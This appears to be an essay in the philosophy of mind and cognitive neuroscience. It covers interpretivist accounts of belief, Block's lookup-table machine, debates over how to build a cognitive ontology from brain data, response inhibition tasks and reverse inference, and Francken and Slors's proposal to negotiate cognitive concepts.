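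### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block imagined a machine that is a harder case for the view that a system has beliefs if it can be interpreted as having them. Its programmers have listed every conversation up to a certain length, for example an hour, in which one side always answers sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine only finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would talk about the weather as sensibly as anyone, but Block thought it obvious that it had no intelligence.

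No one could build this machine, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10⁶⁰ strings of 20 words, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. But a theory of what belief is should be right about impossible machines too, just as Chalmers thought a definition of implementation should be right about his endlessly growing records. Dennett's comparison of stances doesn't clearly help, because nobody could predict the machine's replies by going through the table, while anyone could predict them very well by assuming that it knows it is raining.

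Davidson objected to Alan Turing's test, in which a computer passes if a judge can't tell its typed answers from a person's, because typed answers don't show whether the words have any connection with the world. To know what a speaker means by "rain", an interpreter has to see what causes him to say it, and the speaker needs a history of dealing with rain and with other people. This gives Davidson an answer to Block, whose machine has no such history. But someone could give the machine a camera and also list replies to every possible sequence of images, and after a few years it would have dealt with rain many times.

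The problem with the machine seems to be how it produces its answers. If a woman stops believing that it will rain, she changes her answers to many questions and leaves her umbrella at home. If a programmer changes one reply about rain in the machine's table, all the others stay the same, because no part of the machine plays the same role in producing all of them. The programmers did the reasoning when they wrote the table, much as the person who labelled the paper tape applied the traffic light's rules to it.

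An interpretivist who wants to exclude the machine could therefore require a believer to have some inner state that helps produce many different actions, so that changing the state changes all of them. She would then no longer be a pure interpretivist, and would need to decide how much shared structure is enough. A pure interpretivist has to accept that the machine has beliefs. That position is consistent, but it implies that whether a system works out an answer or has it written down is irrelevant to whether it has beliefs, which seems unacceptable.

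### People who reason badly

Even if interpreters have to find people rational, they can still describe someone who reasons badly. For example, a gambler may always bet on black after five reds because he thinks black is due. His mistake is systematic, but we understand it easily because he knows what a roulette wheel is, wants to win, and bets in a way that would make sense if his belief were true. In Dennett's terms, someone who notices this habit has found a pattern in what a person using a simpler interpretation would treat as noise.

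Stephen Stich objected that this abandons the theory, since we would be predicting the gambler from how he actually thinks rather than from how a rational person would think. The objection is fair against anyone who says that people are ideally rational. It does not refute the weaker claim that we can recognise his error only because most of the rest of his thinking is sound.

Davidson found self-deception harder to explain. A man with a persistent cough insists that he is healthy, changes the subject when friends mention doctors, and quietly rewrites his will. He seems to believe both that he is ill and that he isn't. Cavell explains that Davidson distinguished believing a contradiction from holding two contradictory beliefs separately. He divided the mind into partly independent networks, each fairly rational and more so than the whole. A wish in one network can then cause a belief in another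 without being a reason for it, as the man's fear causes his confidence. But with enough divisions anybody would count as rational, so the divisions explain something only if the man's behaviour gives us other grounds for putting them where we do.

Some people may be so confused that no interpretation of them works. Davidson's view implies that there is no fact about what such people believe, while Fodor could say that they have definite beliefs that nobody can discover.

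### Fiction, causation and the interpreter

Critics have often suspected that Dennett makes beliefs into useful fictions. He compares them to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but which physicists rely on. He contrasts these with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that could enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. Beliefs are like centres of gravity because they let us predict what we otherwise couldn't. Astrologers also describe patterns in people's lives, but Dennett points out that people have got rich by selling those patterns and not by betting on them. This answers the charge of fiction if a belief can be real without being a separate object in the head.

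It is less clear that a pattern can cause anything, but Dennett argues that it can. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour does. He concludes that anyone who finds such a pattern and can test it by changing one thing at a time has found a cause. By that standard, beliefs are causes as much as anything else above the level of physics.

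Davidson had argued in 1963 that reasons must be causes. A man who moves his hand may want to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend, yet do it for only one of these reasons. Davidson could explain the difference only by saying that this reason caused the movement. But anomalous monism makes it hard to see how being a reason helps it cause the movement. Suppose the most newsworthy event of the day is an explosion that destroys a bridge. That event caused the collapse, although its being newsworthy had nothing to do with it. Critics fear that a brain event's being a desire to swat a fly is just as irrelevant to what it causes. Davidson could reply that one event causes another however we describe them, but this doesn't answer the worry. Dennett's test does better, because we can ask whether the man would still have moved his hand if the fly had gone and the friend had stayed. As with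 Inspector Clouseau, though, we might have to look inside the man to find out.

Interpretivism would also lead to a regress if having beliefs required an actual interpreter, because that interpreter would have beliefs and so need another. But Dennett's pattern exists whether or not anyone finds it, so a hermit can have beliefs that nobody has ever ascribed to him. The account is still circular in a milder way, because we can't explain interpretation without mentioning beliefs. This would defeat an attempt to define belief for people who lacked the concept, but Davidson wasn't attempting that. Child also distinguishes the claim that being interpretable *makes* something a believer from the weaker claim that all and only believers are interpretable. The weaker claim doesn't define belief.

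### Whole people and their parts

Davidson and Dennett both interpreted whole people or systems. Davidson's interpreter looks for a coherent pattern in a person's attitudes and actions, and if she finds none, she stops treating him as a person. The data in the dispute about Ella are her beliefs and plans, which Dennett says aren't organs or cells. He treats a belief report as a rough measurement of something spread through the dispositions of a person's brain and body.

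So neither philosopher's argument shows that a neuroscientist may say that one brain area believes, decides or remembers something. That claim needs its own defence, and Davidson gave a reason to hesitate before making it. According to Cavell, Davidson thought that information may be represented in a system even if no one can interpret the system as *having* that information. A neuroscientist who finds a signal for rain in part of a woman's brain, or an engineer who finds one in a computer program, has not yet found anything that believes it is raining.

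## Why brain data alone cannot fix the list of cognitive concepts

Before neuroscientists can look for the mechanism of a capacity, they need a list of capacities. A *cognitive ontology* is such a list, including the distinctions it draws between capacities. Klein (2024) notes in *Cognitive Ontology* that every scientific theory presupposes an ontology; chemistry, for example, presupposes one of atoms and molecules. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, describe a complaint from critics that psychology's main categories, such as attention, memory, perception and emotion, still roughly match those William James used in 1890 and came more from intuition than from experiments.

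Many neuroscientists hope to correct the list by studying the brain. Francken and colleagues call the usual way of doing this *mechanistic anchoring*. On this view, two capacities are the same if and only if the same kind of mechanism produces them. Researchers should therefore split a capacity if two kinds of mechanism produce it, and merge two capacities if one kind produces both.

Francken and colleagues argue that brain mechanisms don't give researchers a neutral way to decide whether two cognitive capacities are the same, because researchers already need some idea of the capacities in order to tell the mechanisms apart. Still, separating capacities by their mechanisms often seems right. In the early twentieth century, for example, a German horse called Clever Hans gave correct answers to sums by watching for small movements that his questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right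 answer. Nobody now thinks that Hans had the capacity that a person uses to add numbers.

### Two tests of response inhibition

In the stop signal task, the subject has to cancel a key press if a signal appears. In the Simon task, which looks quite different, she might have to press a left-hand key for a green square and a right-hand key for a red one, wherever the square appears on the screen. She responds more slowly to a green square on the right than to one on the left. The usual explanation is that she automatically starts to prepare a response on the side where she sees the square, and if that is the wrong side, she has to interrupt it before pressing the correct key. If she takes 400 milliseconds when the sides match and 430 when they don't, the experimenter attributes the extra 30 milliseconds to this conflict.

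Researchers commonly treat both the Simon task and a task in which the subject has to withhold a response as measures of response inhibition. But the Simon task requires the subject to make a different response, so it might instead measure how people choose between responses. Francken and colleagues call the difficulty of showing that a task measures the intended capacity the *operationalisation problem*.

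The experimenter can check whether scores on the two tasks agree. If people who stop quickly also tend to have short delays in the Simon task, that is some evidence that both tasks measure response inhibition, but both scores might just depend on how alert people are. If the scores don't agree, the experimenter can't tell whether one task is a bad measure of response inhibition or each is a good measure of something different.

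Strict *operationalists* avoided the problem by defining each capacity by the task that measures it. On this definition, the stop signal task and the Simon task measure different capacities because they are different tasks. But neither task would measure the capacity someone uses when she goes home after two glasses of wine, which is the kind of capacity psychologists hope to learn about by studying key presses.

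The experimenter needs evidence other than key presses, and a brain scanner seems to provide it. For instance, psychologists test memory with both memorised word lists and childhood recollections, but McDermott and colleagues showed in 2009 that the two activate partly different brain regions. By the same reasoning, a supporter of mechanistic anchoring will say that the stop signal task and the Simon task measure the same capacity if one mechanism is at work in both.

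### How finely to describe a mechanism

Suppose the experimenter has perfect recordings. In the stop signal task, they show a group of cells sending a signal that halts all movement. In the Simon task, they show many of the same cells sending a signal that holds back one hand and leaves the other free. The two tasks share a mechanism if she describes it as "a signal suppresses a prepared movement", but not if she also specifies which movements the signal suppresses.

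Researchers can't settle which cognitive concepts to use by always preferring more detail about the brain. No two people's brains match cell for cell, and even one person's brain changes from moment to moment, so in enough detail every act of stopping has its own mechanism. With too little detail, nearly everything in the brain counts as the same mechanism, because it all involves cells affecting other cells. Francken and colleagues call this the *abstraction problem*. Bechtel and Mundale had complained that philosophers describe psychology coarsely and brains finely, but someone who describes both at the same level of detail still has to choose that level.

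Real cases are no easier to classify than the imaginary one. Human eyes have different receptors for different colours. Cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) have receptors that register only brightness, but they can tell some colours apart by changing the colour of cells that lie over the receptors. Someone could reasonably call this either colour vision or a different capacity that does a similar job.

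Francken and colleagues answer that a difference between mechanisms matters if it is relevant to what researchers want to explain, predict or control. A doctor whose patient keeps reaching with the wrong hand has to distinguish the two signals in the imaginary case, while someone who studies impulsiveness in general might not. This policy is sensible, but it doesn't help the experimenter. She can't tell which differences are relevant to response inhibition until she knows whether it includes holding back one hand in favour of the other, and she looked at the brain to find that out.

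### What belongs to the mechanism

The *boundary problem*, as Francken and colleagues call it, is how to decide which of the things a mechanism needs are parts of it and which are background conditions. A person can't respond to a stop signal without seeing it, or without a supply of blood to her brain. Nobody would count her heart as part of the mechanism for response inhibition, but it is less clear whether to count the cells that detect the signal. Similarly, an electromagnet attracts no iron without electric power, but we could count the power source as either a part of the magnet or a background condition.

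Neuroscientists usually deal with it by subtraction. They measure brain activity during a task and during a control condition, and count only the difference. Suppose three processes are involved in the two tasks:

| Process | Stop signal appears | Square is on the "wrong" side |
|---|---|---|
| A: noticing something unexpected | active | active |
| B: halting all movement | active | inactive |
| C: holding back one hand | inactive | active |

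If the controls are ordinary trials, with no stop signal or with the square on the matching side, the experimenter finds A and B for the first task and A and C for the second, and may conclude that the tasks share mechanism A. If the controls instead include something equally unexpected that calls for no change of response, A cancels out, and the experimenter finds only B for the first task and C for the second, with nothing in common. The subject's brain works the same way whichever controls the experimenter uses.

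The second set of controls is better if noticing the unexpected is only a background condition for response inhibition, and worse if noticing is part of inhibition. To decide which is true, the experimenter needs a model of what each task requires, and finding that model was the problem she started with. Francken and colleagues call this circle the *cycle of kinds*, in which researchers sort capacities by their mechanisms but also have to sort mechanisms by the capacities they produce.

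The choice isn't arbitrary, because the mechanisms in any acceptable list must exist. As with alignment maps, once the experimenter has fixed a grain and a boundary, she can't also choose whether the two tasks share a mechanism. The cycle of kinds is an argument only against the idea that brain data could also supply the grain and the boundary. *What Can the Mind Tell Us About the Brain?* reaches a similar view from the history of research on perception and memory. It argues that psychology guided discoveries about the brain in those areas, although findings about the brain are still evidence for psychologists.

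### Shared regions and scattered capacities

*How to build a cognitive ontology* describes a *many-to-many mapping* between cognitive capacities and the tasks and brain regions associated with them, which makes mechanisms harder to sort. For example, psychologists measure working memory with several tasks, including one in which people repeat a series of digits and another in which they must keep updating the digits they remember. Psychologists also use a single card-sorting task to measure both working memory and the capacity to switch between tasks.

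Brain regions do not match cognitive capacities one to one. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* (2022) reviews an experiment by Çukur and colleagues, who scanned people while they watched videos and looked for either humans or vehicles. The responses of almost every region of the cortex shifted depending on what people were looking for. Merabet and colleagues gave blindfolded people with normal sight five days of intensive braille training, then used magnetic stimulation to show that the "visual" cortex had become causally involved in touch. One capacity can also have several neural bases. Tang and colleagues found that native speakers of Chinese and native speakers of English did simple arithmetic equally well but with markedly different patterns of brain activity.

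This overlap makes it risky to infer from a scan which capacity someone was using, a step that neuroscientists call *reverse inference*. Suppose a region is active in 80 per cent of experiments on response inhibition and 40 per cent of other experiments, and that one experiment in ten is on response inhibition. Out of 1,000 experiments, 100 are on response inhibition, and the region is active in 80 of them. It is also active in 360 of the other 900. If we know only that the region was active, the chance that the experiment was on response inhibition is 80 in 440, or about 18 per cent. That is higher than the initial 10 per cent, but the experiment is still much more likely to have been on something else.

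A supporter of mechanistic anchoring can reply that regions are the wrong thing to look at. Each capacity may have its own network of cells, with several networks running through the same regions. The scans don't rule this out, because they measure a region's overall activity and can't distinguish the networks within it. However, the 2022 review argues that the way the brain divides into working parts depends on the task. If so, researchers can't first list the parts and then ask what each one is for.

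Recovery from brain damage is also hard to explain if each part of the brain has a fixed job. Patients often regain a lost ability, perhaps because a healthy region takes over the work of the damaged one. We might then expect them to lose whatever the healthy region used to do, but *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* found few reports of such losses. Some stroke patients' language even improved after arm therapy.

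### A mechanism for everything

The philosopher Beate Krickel argues that even if we solved the problems of grain and boundary and knew exactly which mechanisms a brain contains, we couldn't derive a meaningful list of capacities from those mechanisms alone. She calls this the *triviality problem*. Roughly, mechanisms are too easy to find, because there is one for anything a person can do. People can cancel a key press when they hear a tone, when they see a red light, or while they are humming, and there is a mechanism for each. If having a mechanism were enough for a place on the list, all of these would be separate capacities, and so would anything else an experimenter could ask people to do.

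Gessell (2021) tells the story of Hermann, a young neuroscientist who looks for the neural correlates of all the main faculties in the psychology of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. Hermann uses the same methods as his colleagues and easily finds neural correlates for Kant's faculty of judgment. But this is poor evidence for Kant's list, because people's brains will be active in some way during any task he gives them.

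Krickel still thinks that mechanisms are useful evidence for which list is right, namely the one that best systematises the subject. For example, if the same mechanism cancels a key press after a tone and after a red light, what psychologists learn about one case will probably hold for the other, so it makes sense to treat them as one capacity.

### Rebuilding the list from brain data

Neuroscientists who want to reform the list of cognitive concepts know that its current categories are unreliable. Russell Poldrack and colleagues presented the *Cognitive Atlas* in 2011 as a foundation for a more orderly list of capacities and the tasks that measure them. Burnston's *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* describes how researchers use such databases. They gather results from many different brain-scanning studies, label each study with the capacity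 it investigates, and look for the pattern of activity that best distinguishes that capacity from others. If no method could tell studies of response inhibition from studies of response selection, that would be a reason to merge the two concepts.

In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed that researchers look at every task that activates a brain region and find a single function that explains them all. They tried this with part of the left fusiform, which other researchers had linked to written words, to the appearance of animals, and to touch combined with vision. They concluded that it integrates sensory cues with motor output. Klein objected in 2012 that it's hard to find a brain region that *doesn't* do this, and Krickel and Goddu agree. A function that covers everything a region does may be too broad to predict anything.

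Michael Anderson, who has emphasised how often the same brain regions take part in quite different tasks, looked to brain data for a new taxonomy to replace the inherited one. One way to build it could be to ignore the names of capacities, record how active each region is in hundreds of tasks, and search for a small number of statistical factors that account for the results. A factor might matter in both the stop signal task and reading aloud, for example, but have no everyday name. According to Krickel and Goddu, the difficulty for radical approaches is to show that their new categories are cognitive and not just mathematical constructions.

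Burnston objects that the databases offer no guidance on how to change the existing list, because researchers index their studies by it. This seems too strong, since researchers who start with a bad list can learn from their data that it is bad. Astronomers once listed the morning star and the evening star as two objects, and they could still use observations filed under those headings to discover that both were Venus.

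The reformers have an even better reply to the charge of circularity. A new grouping makes predictions, and nobody can make them come true by choosing a convenient description. If the stop signal task and the Simon task belong together, a drug that improves performance on one should usually improve performance on the other, and a statistical model of brain activity in one should help predict activity in the other.

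*Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy* (2026) studies how cognitive tasks relate by using transfer learning on brain scans, in which researchers train a model on one set of data and measure how much the training helps with another. If training on the stop signal task helped more with the Simon task than with a memory task, the stop signal and Simon tasks would have something in common, whatever researchers called it. But the result wouldn't show whether both tasks involved suppressing a movement or only noticing something unexpected. To find out, researchers would have to add tasks that separate the two, and they would choose those tasks with some idea of response inhibition in mind.

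Krickel and Goddu look to evolutionary biology for a way to decide when two cognitive capacities are the same. Biologists count a human arm, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing as the same body part despite their different uses, but they count a dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin as different parts, although both are for swimming. The arm, flipper and wing count as the same part because they share a common ancestry and, on a recent account, a developmental mechanism without which the body cannot grow the part. Krickel and Goddu propose that two cognitive capacities are the same if and only if the same mechanism of this sort produces them as animals grow and learn.

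Sheep can learn a version of the stop signal task, so we could use Krickel and Goddu's proposal to test whether sheep and people stop themselves by the same capacity. Its advantage is that the standard doesn't depend on what a particular researcher wants to explain, but researchers must still choose how much detail to include. For example, Krickel and Goddu discuss whether birds learn song by the same developmental mechanism that children use to learn grammar, and they say that researchers would have to compare the "mechanistic architecture" of the two. How similar these look will depend on the level of detail the researchers choose.

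*How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes building the list for a particular purpose instead of looking for a neutral standard. Researchers would collect the tasks used to study a capacity, group them by several criteria, weigh those criteria to suit the purpose, and only then name the groups. The criteria might include the history of the tasks, the brain activity they produce and the opinions of experts. In a made-up example, five working memory tasks end up in two groups, one for holding information in mind and one for manipulating it. Someone who wanted to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease might weigh the criteria differently and get other groups. The proposal is practical, but it doesn't yet specify how to set the weights or test the result. Without a test, researchers could keep a bad list just because it suits them.

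Burnston goes further and argues that capacities such as memory don't explain behaviour at all. He thinks the explanation lies in how the brain processes information in a particular task, and that the names of capacities are only useful hints about which differences between tasks to investigate.

### Thermometers and temperature

Francken and colleagues don't think the cycle of kinds is vicious, because researchers often end up with a different question from the one they started with and can answer it with a new experiment. The cycle would be vicious if they always came back to exactly the same question.

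Their example is how expectations help people make out a picture in a noisy image. A 2002 study suggested that expectations suppress early visual activity that matches them, so that only the unexpected part reaches later stages. A 2003 study suggested that expectations sharpen the matching activity instead. Both mechanisms count as expectation helping vision in a coarse description, but they work in opposite ways in a finer one. In 2012 Kok and colleagues taught people to expect certain striped patterns after certain sounds, and the results so far favour sharpening. Researchers thus made progress on the question of grain that the two earlier studies had raised, using a task that neither study had used.

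Francken and colleagues compare this process to the history of thermometers, as the philosopher Hasok Chang tells it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People started with the feeling of hot and cold. They then noticed that some liquids expand as they get warmer, which gave them a rough instrument. One can make a thermometer by marking the level of the liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, then dividing the distance between the marks into 100 equal steps. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at 0 and at 100 but can disagree in between, so they can't all be right. Finding out which is right would require comparing them with the true temperature, but measuring that temperature already requires a thermometer.

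Experimenters could make progress without a perfect instrument. For instance, if several thermometers of the same kind gave different readings in the same bath of water, experimenters could tell that the kind was unreliable without knowing the true temperature. Better instruments led to a better concept of temperature, which scientists then used to correct the instruments. They could also correct the sense of hot and cold they had started from, since metal in a cold room feels colder than wood at the same temperature. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*.

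The study of response inhibition may be at an early stage of the same process. According to Francken and colleagues, researchers group the stop signal task with the Simon task partly because both seem to require a distinctive mental effort. That is about as good a starting point as the feeling of warmth was for studying temperature. Brain recordings might then suggest that halting all movement differs from holding back one hand. New tasks could test the two separately, and "response inhibition" might eventually be dropped from the list or cover only one of them.

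Temperature had some advantages over cognitive concepts, though. Freezing and boiling water gave experimenters two fixed points, while psychologists have no situation that everyone accepts as requiring a certain amount of response inhibition. Physicists also developed a theory connecting temperature to the motion of molecules. Francken and colleagues accept that tasks, capacities and mechanisms might fit together in more than one stable way, and that scientists might settle on a poor arrangement because they haven't thought of a better one. Francken and colleagues leave open whether a science should keep several arrangements at once and how to compare them, which leaves room for the negotiation over concepts that Francken and Slors described in 2019.

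## Negotiating which concept fits a brain process

If brain recordings alone can't tell researchers whether two tasks both measure response inhibition, somebody has to decide. Francken and Slors think that ordinary speakers, philosophers and neuroscientists have to decide together, and that the same goes for attention, free will and the self. In outline, their argument is:

1. Ordinary speakers, philosophers and neuroscientists all use commonsense cognitive concepts, and none of these groups has the authority to settle what the concepts mean for the others.
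2. Descriptions of what neurons do and descriptions of behaviour in terms of these concepts are so far apart that nobody knows exactly how they fit together.
3. So the concepts neither reduce to neural processes nor name functions that those processes implement.
4. That leaves interpretation. Nothing fixes in advance which concept best captures a task, which best describes what part of a brain does, or which belong on the list of capacities at all.
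5. Since nobody owns the concepts, people choose between interpretations by negotiating, and all three groups have an equal vote.

Ideally, the negotiation would be a cycle. For example, philosophers would start from how people talk about lying and work out what lying involves. Experimenters would use that analysis to design a task and learn something about the brain. Their results would suggest a new understanding of lying, which might eventually change how people talk about it.

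### Who owns the concepts

Francken and Slors argue that most concepts like attention must be human constructions, because people in different parts of the world describe minds differently. If attention were instead a natural kind like gold, whose nature scientists discover, neuroscientists could claim the final say on what it is. *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist* (Gessell, 2021) gives an example of these differences from personality research. A test developed in China measures traits such as "Face" and "Ren Qing" (an orientation towards relationships), which belong to a factor that doesn't reduce to other personality theories.

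Variation proves less than this, though. People also used to disagree about whether whales are fish, and zoologists settled the matter. The argument works only for concepts that are more like "weed". A botanist can find out everything about dandelions except whether they are weeds, because that depends on where people want them to grow. "Lying" and "free will" seem partly like this, since people use them to decide whom to trust and whom to blame. Whether a brain process is memory seems more like the question about whales, which research could settle.

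Some philosophers accuse neuroscientists of misusing words from ordinary language. Francken and Slors answer that it may now be normal to use these words in neuroscience, and that ordinary language keeps changing. For example, people say that adrenaline is racing through their bodies, and some addicts call themselves "endorphin-challenged".

The first premise therefore seems right about what many of these words mean, but it doesn't imply that people can decide the facts by agreement. Once people have agreed to use "memory" in the broad sense that applies to sea slugs, only an experiment can show whether a particular slug has a memory.

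### What a laboratory calls a lie

PsyPost's *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie* describes an experiment in which participants wore a cap that recorded their brains' electrical activity. Each participant had to lie about one category of personal question and answer the rest truthfully. For example, a participant who had to lie about "origin" and wasn't born in Germany would answer "yes" to "Birth country = Germany?" A cue indicated the category two and a half seconds before each question. Brain activity after the cue for a lie differed measurably from activity after the other cues.

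The participant in this experiment may not have lied. She was following an instruction, and the experimenter knew which category she would answer falsely about. A witness who lies in court chooses to, wants the jury to believe her, and risks prison if caught. The signal also might not be specific to false answers. Only a quarter of the prompts required a false answer, so the participant had to notice a less common cue, remember the special rule for it and prepare to hold back her usual answer. She would have to do the same in a game where she pressed the left key for most colours and the right key for green.

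*Neuroscience and everyday life* (2018), also by Francken and Slors, calls this gap between scientific findings and everyday concerns the *translation problem*. Some experimenters have narrowed it by letting participants decide for themselves whether to deceive someone for gain. But a participant who cheats for a few euros still differs from a defendant who has rehearsed his story for a year.

American judges have rejected brain scans as evidence of lying. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016) describes a Maryland murder trial in which the judge excluded a scan that might have helped the defendant, because scientists did not generally accept the method. Larger and better studies could overcome that objection, but a participant who follows instructions to give false answers still wouldn't be lying.

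The 2018 paper suggests three ways for neuroscientists to deal with the translation problem. They could introduce new concepts that people might use to describe themselves, refine existing ones, or change people's views about when a concept applies, such as when someone is responsible for what she did. The blogger Neuroskeptic (2017), in *Can Neuroscience Inform Everyday Life?*, replies that there is no problem to solve. Biologists have learned a lot about the retina without changing how people use their eyes or think about vision, and he expects the same of research on decision-making.

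Neuroskeptic's example is weaker than it looks. In the seventeenth century, Edme Mariotte wondered what people see at the point where the optic nerve enters the eye, and discovered a blind spot that everybody has and hardly anyone notices. So anatomy taught people something about their own vision, though Neuroskeptic is right that it didn't change what they mean by "see".

### From "hard to define" to "not implemented"

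Other neuroscientists also think everyday concepts fit brains poorly. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* points out that psychological concepts link people's behaviour to social and environmental conditions, and were not designed to explain how neurons produce that behaviour. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, complains that neuroscientists use such words both to name what needs explaining and to explain it, as when they say we remember because we have memory. A reply to him, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, agrees that neuroscientists' concepts have not improved as impressively as their instruments.

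The third step of the argument is the problem. Francken and Slors doubt that researchers will ever, in practice, turn a definition that philosophers accept into an experiment and then find the neural processes that carry out exactly that function. But this is a claim about what researchers can do, and such processes could exist even if researchers never found them. Someone who finds an old calculating machine in an attic may never work out what it calculates, but it still calculates something. Similarly, Jonas and Kording's lesions didn't reveal the adders in their processor, although it contained them.

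Francken and Slors could reply that the processor's parts had definite functions, while "lying" may not name any definite function. This is a better argument, but it leads to a different conclusion. Suppose that "lying" could mean either saying what one believes to be false or doing so to mislead someone. The participant who answers "yes" about Germany lies in the first sense but not in the second. Her brain might contain a mechanism for the first, such as one that holds back true answers, and no separate mechanism for the second. People have to choose which sense they are interested in, and that choice is an interpretation. Once they have chosen, they can't settle by negotiation whether her brain has a mechanism for lying in that sense.

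The same distinction applies to evidence accumulation. Experimenters can test whether neurons in the parietal cortex keep a running total of the evidence, because Wald's rule specifies what the total should be. But they can't establish by experiment that this process should be called "deciding". Someone who tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants has made a decision without accumulating any evidence.

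A process also need not carry out *exactly* the function in the definition. A heart with a slightly leaky valve is still a pump. Lewis allowed for this when he said that the occupant of a role need only come close to fitting it. Somebody then has to judge what is close enough, and Francken and Slors can fairly call that judgement an interpretation too.

The third step should therefore claim only that neuroscientists can't work out which function to look for from a commonsense concept alone. Interpretation then comes before the search for an implementation but doesn't replace it. This claim is weaker than the one Francken and Slors wanted, but it still leaves plenty to negotiate.

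### Persons and their parts

Some critics think that certain interpretations shouldn't be on the table at all. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker object to saying that a brain believes, decides or remembers anything. They call this the *mereological fallacy* ("mereology" is the study of parts and wholes), which consists in ascribing to part of an animal what only the whole animal can do. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that such words apply only to human beings and to what behaves like them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

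1. We tell whether someone remembers the way home by what she says and does, such as whether she turns left at the church.
2. Her hippocampus doesn't say anything or turn left anywhere.
3. So nothing could count as her hippocampus remembering the way home, or as its having forgotten.
4. "Her hippocampus remembers the way home" is therefore not a mistake about the brain. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* explains, Bennett and Hacker think that such sentences have no sense, so they can't even be false.

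In *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, Schaal (2005) reports that Bennett and Hacker think neuroscientists are still largely dualists without noticing it. Descartes said that the soul thinks and perceives, and neuroscientists now say that the brain does, so they keep the old picture of an inner thinker.

Dennett (2007), in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, answered them. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, explains that Dennett thinks we can take the intentional stance towards parts of a brain if we ascribe simpler and simpler abilities to them. Suppose a woman recognises a friend. One part of her brain might "look for" edges, another might "guess" which edges form a face, and a third might "compare" the face with others. None of these parts recognises her friend, and each has parts that do even less, down to cells that merely become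 active when enough of their neighbours do. The explanation therefore doesn't need a little person inside the head who would need explaining in turn.

Dennett also objected to Bennett and Hacker's sharp distinction between philosophers' questions about sense and scientists' questions about truth. *Do Brains Think?* reports his point that answers to questions about concepts are surely true or false as well. If so, someone who claims that a word makes no sense when applied to brains could be wrong about how people use it. Words also acquire new uses. "Computer", for example, once meant a person who did calculations for a living.

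*Minds, Brains, and Capacities* objects that neuroscientists who use "remember" in a technical sense have to explain that sense and keep it apart from the ordinary one. It adds that they can't use the technical sense to answer the question that first interested people, which was about ordinary remembering.

Saying that a brain region believes or expects something can make sense, contrary to Bennett and Hacker, but they are right that it invites a bad inference. Suppose neuroscientists agree to say that a region "expects rain" if forecasts of rain raise its activity and its activity prepares the arm to reach for an umbrella. That claim has a clear meaning, and they can test it. But they can't conclude that the *woman* expects rain, because the rest of her brain may always stop this region's activity from affecting what she does. Similarly, a jury wants to know whether the witness herself lied,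 since she took the oath, rather than any part of her brain.

### Rules for the negotiation

Francken and Slors describe a negotiation but give no procedure for it. The method in *How to build a cognitive ontology* comes close to one. In this method, researchers group tasks by criteria weighted to suit a purpose, then test the groups in their intended use before naming them.

Most of the negotiating would be about the weights, so it is worth seeing how much they can matter. Consider three of the paper's working memory tasks. In forward digit span, people repeat a list of digits. In backward digit span, they repeat it in reverse. In the n-back task, they watch a stream of digits and respond when one matches the digit, say, two places earlier. Suppose researchers scored the similarity of two pairs of tasks from 0 to 1 (these numbers are invented):

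| Pair of tasks | Shared history | Brain activity | Experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward span and backward span | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Backward span and n-back | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the first pair averages 0.57 and the second 0.53, so backward span belongs with forward span. If history counts for 20 per cent and the other two criteria 40 per cent each, the first pair scores 0.50 and the second 0.60, so backward span moves to the n-back group. Researchers might call the group containing backward span "memory for lists" in the first case and "manipulating information in mind" in the second. The paper's hypothetical example also gives more weight to brain activity and experts.

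The method makes the choice visible, so a critic can ask why history counts for only 20 per cent, but there is still no rule for answering that question. Experts also have more influence than ordinary speakers. In the example, experts have their own criterion, while ordinary speakers supply only the word "memory" at the start and perhaps some of the names at the end.

The paper's account of *validity*, meaning what makes a grouping a good one, has a more serious problem. It justifies a grouping by the choice and weighting of the criteria that produced it. If nothing else justified a grouping, researchers could never discover that they had chosen badly. They need a test that doesn't depend on those choices. For example, if backward span and n-back really belong together, practising one should improve people's scores on the other more than it improves their forward span.

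The paper anticipates the charge of relativism and raises three objections to the belief in one true set of criteria. The belief makes a strong assumption about how mind and brain are related, it runs into the cycle of kinds if someone looks for the criteria in the brain, and it rules out having several sets for different purposes. The third objection will only persuade someone who already wants several sets. The second is stronger, but a realist could still look for evidence in how tasks affect one another instead of in the brain alone.

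*Language and/or memory* proposes, more modestly, that researchers needn't agree on what language or memory is, as long as each states the precise aim of her experiment. That would prevent many quarrels between laboratories, but it would be less help to a judge, who has to decide what the result means for someone else's purpose.

### Dividing the territory

Dewhurst would rather keep everyday and neuroscientific concepts separate than negotiate between them. When people say that a friend believes something or is brave, he argues, they mean only that she is disposed to behave in certain ways, and no discovery about mechanisms could show that they are wrong. Neuroscientists can then freely revise their own list of capacities. Dewhurst discusses an analysis by Lenartowicz and colleagues, who compared brain-imaging results for several capacities. The results for response selection were distinctive,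 but they found no clear difference between those for working memory, response inhibition and cognitive control. Neuroscientists might merge the last three, while everyone else could still describe a person as having a terrible memory but admirable self-control.

He accepts that some scientific ideas slip into everyday language, as "the unconscious" did in the twentieth century, but he thinks deliberate attempts to change how people talk about minds will probably fail or do harm.

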